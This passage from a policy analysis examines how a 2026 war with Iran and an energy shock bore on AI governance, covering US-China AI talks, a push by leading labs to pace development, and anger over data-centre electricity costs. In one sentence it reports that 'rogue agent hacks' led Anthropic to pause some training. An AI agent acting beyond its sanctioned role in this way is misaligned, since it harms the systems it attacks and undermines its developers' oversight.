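Politicians don't always give their real reasons, so the dates of the changes are firmer evidence than what politicians say about them. Three of the five changes were under way before the first strikes on Iran. The other two made AI rules stricter during a war and an energy shock, the opposite of what the pessimists would expect. The Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic fit their expectations, but it also began before the war.

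### Washington and Beijing

The war briefly delayed talks between the United States and China. Trump had planned to visit Beijing from 31 March to 2 April, but he postponed the trip in mid-March, according to Geo News' *Trump postpones trip to Beijing as Iran war delays China reset*. Semafor's *Trump to postpone Xi summit over Iran war* listed technology among the planned subjects and reported that he wanted to stay in Washington to manage the war. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says China Meeting ‘Reset’ After Delay Amid Iran War* (2026) reported that Trump put the delay at about a month and a half. He was in Beijing by 14 May.

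The summit made modest progress on AI. Afterward, Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors, and China confirmed on 19 May that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. But *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found the discussion of AI "surprisingly muted" and noted that Washington had not itself announced a dialogue. The two governments then took four months to hold the first dialogue, much longer than the war had delayed the summit.

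There is little sign that the war helped by giving the two presidents a common problem. Beijing had refused an American request to help reopen the Strait of Hormuz. After the summit, the White House said both leaders agreed that Iran must not have a nuclear weapon, but Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* points out that Chinese statements didn't confirm this.

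Hacking was a more likely reason for the US and China to talk. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reported that the Trump administration had pressed Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. An analyst expected the talks to begin with basic definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model.

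The United States and China tried to keep other disputes from disrupting their AI talks. At the meeting where American officials proposed a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, they left chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported agreement on the channel six days after that meeting. CBS News reported that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

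By then the United States had twice blockaded Iranian ports, and China buys most of Iran's oil exports. It then imposed new chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but the meeting went ahead and produced the agreement on military AI. The war directly threatened China's oil supply but delayed the meeting by weeks at most, whereas pessimists expect outside conflicts to close channels like this one.

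The AI channel between the US and China could still be fragile. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' trade negotiations. A tariff fight that stopped the trade talks might therefore stop the AI talks too. Whether the tariff truce lasts probably depends on a meeting between Trump and Xi in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne.

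The agreements also require little of either side. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected officials to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but that in September Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump opposed global AI regulation at the same gathering, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The talks were limited by the AI race, which the two countries would have been in even without a war.

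### The calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 the leading American AI companies publicly asked to go slower, which neither pessimists nor optimists had predicted. Pressure had been building inside the companies. In July, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported on a statement in which employees asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. No company felt able to stop alone. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares this problem to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do worse because neither can trust the other.

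*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had paused some of its training by 2 September because of the hacks. The next day the state legislators asked all frontier laboratories to negotiate a common pace of development that outsiders could verify. An Anthropic researcher then resigned, warning of the threat to humanity. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on 12 September.

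In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), an Associated Press story, Amodei's proposals to governments run from the easiest to the hardest:

1. Ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
2. Test models for dangerous abilities before release, perhaps through a global standards body.
3. Set a speed limit for AI that can build improved versions of itself.
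4. Limit the overall pace of AI development, or pause it.

He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles without removing either side's deterrent. Altman agreed that the benefits of a slower pace would outweigh the drawbacks and said that competitive pressure on America did not justify recklessness.

The explanations concerned AI's own behaviour. The war, by then more than six months old, hardly featured in them. The fall in AI shares can't have prompted the calls, because it did not begin until October. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suspects a commercial motive, since a costly race to build the largest model may not be the best way to attract customers. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, so investors' opinions mattered to them. But these were ordinary commercial pressures,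 not an outside shock.

The practical results have been small. Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that such audits would remain voluntary and under company control until the commitments were firm and public. The White House accord signed that month doesn't limit speed either.

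Several obstacles appeared almost at once. China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow down. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few powerful laboratories in one country write the rules with an exemption from competition law.

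Then in October Meta released models that reached the frontier. Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argues that this ended any hope of a coordinated slowdown, because a single company can defeat one by refusing to take part. The race models predict roughly this outcome when no regulator can slow everyone at once.

Amodei's second essay proposes principles for a law, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

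It is not obvious what such a limit should measure. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how well their models predict unseen data after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. A cap on that measure would be easy to get around. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that predicted data about equally well but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Anthropic warns that laboratories under a pretraining cap would do more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

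### Electricity bills

An energy shock could lead to tighter AI rules if people blamed AI for it. The Asia Group expects that lasting increases in fuel, electricity and food prices would make it harder for struggling households to accept trillion-dollar spending on data centres. It says the Hormuz crisis increased existing anger over data centres and might bring stricter regulation than the industry is ready for.

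The anger in the United States came first. PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, pays power stations to be available when demand is highest. The price it pays rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 to $270 for the next. PJM's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the later year's cost to data centres, or about $140 for each person the grid serves, although businesses pay part of it. In November 2025 voters in Georgia, angry about rising bills, gave Democrats two seats on the commission that regulates electricity prices.

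The war can only have added a little to this. American gas prices had risen by about 10 percent by July. If gas cost $3.50 per million British thermal units (BTU) before the rise, and a power station burns seven million BTU to make a megawatt-hour, the fuel for each megawatt-hour cost $24.50. A 10 percent rise adds $2.45, or about a quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour. Even if gas set the price of all electricity, a household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $26 more a year. Petrol and food prices may have hurt households more, but it is harder to blame data centres for those.

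Rules that come from this anger usually protect bill payers. In 2025 Texas required large new electricity users to cut their demand in emergencies, and Oregon created a separate class of electricity prices for data centres. Neither law requires developers to test their models. The laws could still slow AI by making compute more expensive or delaying the construction of data centres. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute suggested to Huamani and Chan that governments could deliberately slow AI by limiting data centres' access to electricity and water. But a company may build in another state instead, and limits that held back only American companies would shrink their lead over China.

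Some politicians have linked anger about energy bills to concern about AI. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national halt to new data centres, partly because he thought AI was moving too fast for democracy to keep up. A campaign like his could turn anger about bills into support for controls on AI, and a larger energy shock would help it do so.

Europe suffered more from the gas shortage, but its strictest limits on data centres also predate the war. In Ireland, where data centres used 22 percent of metered electricity in 2024, the grid operator had largely stopped connecting new ones around Dublin several years earlier. The United States may be less sheltered next time, because companies there are building more gas export terminals. Once those open, foreign buyers can bid for more American gas, and another closure of the strait could raise American electricity bills much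 further.
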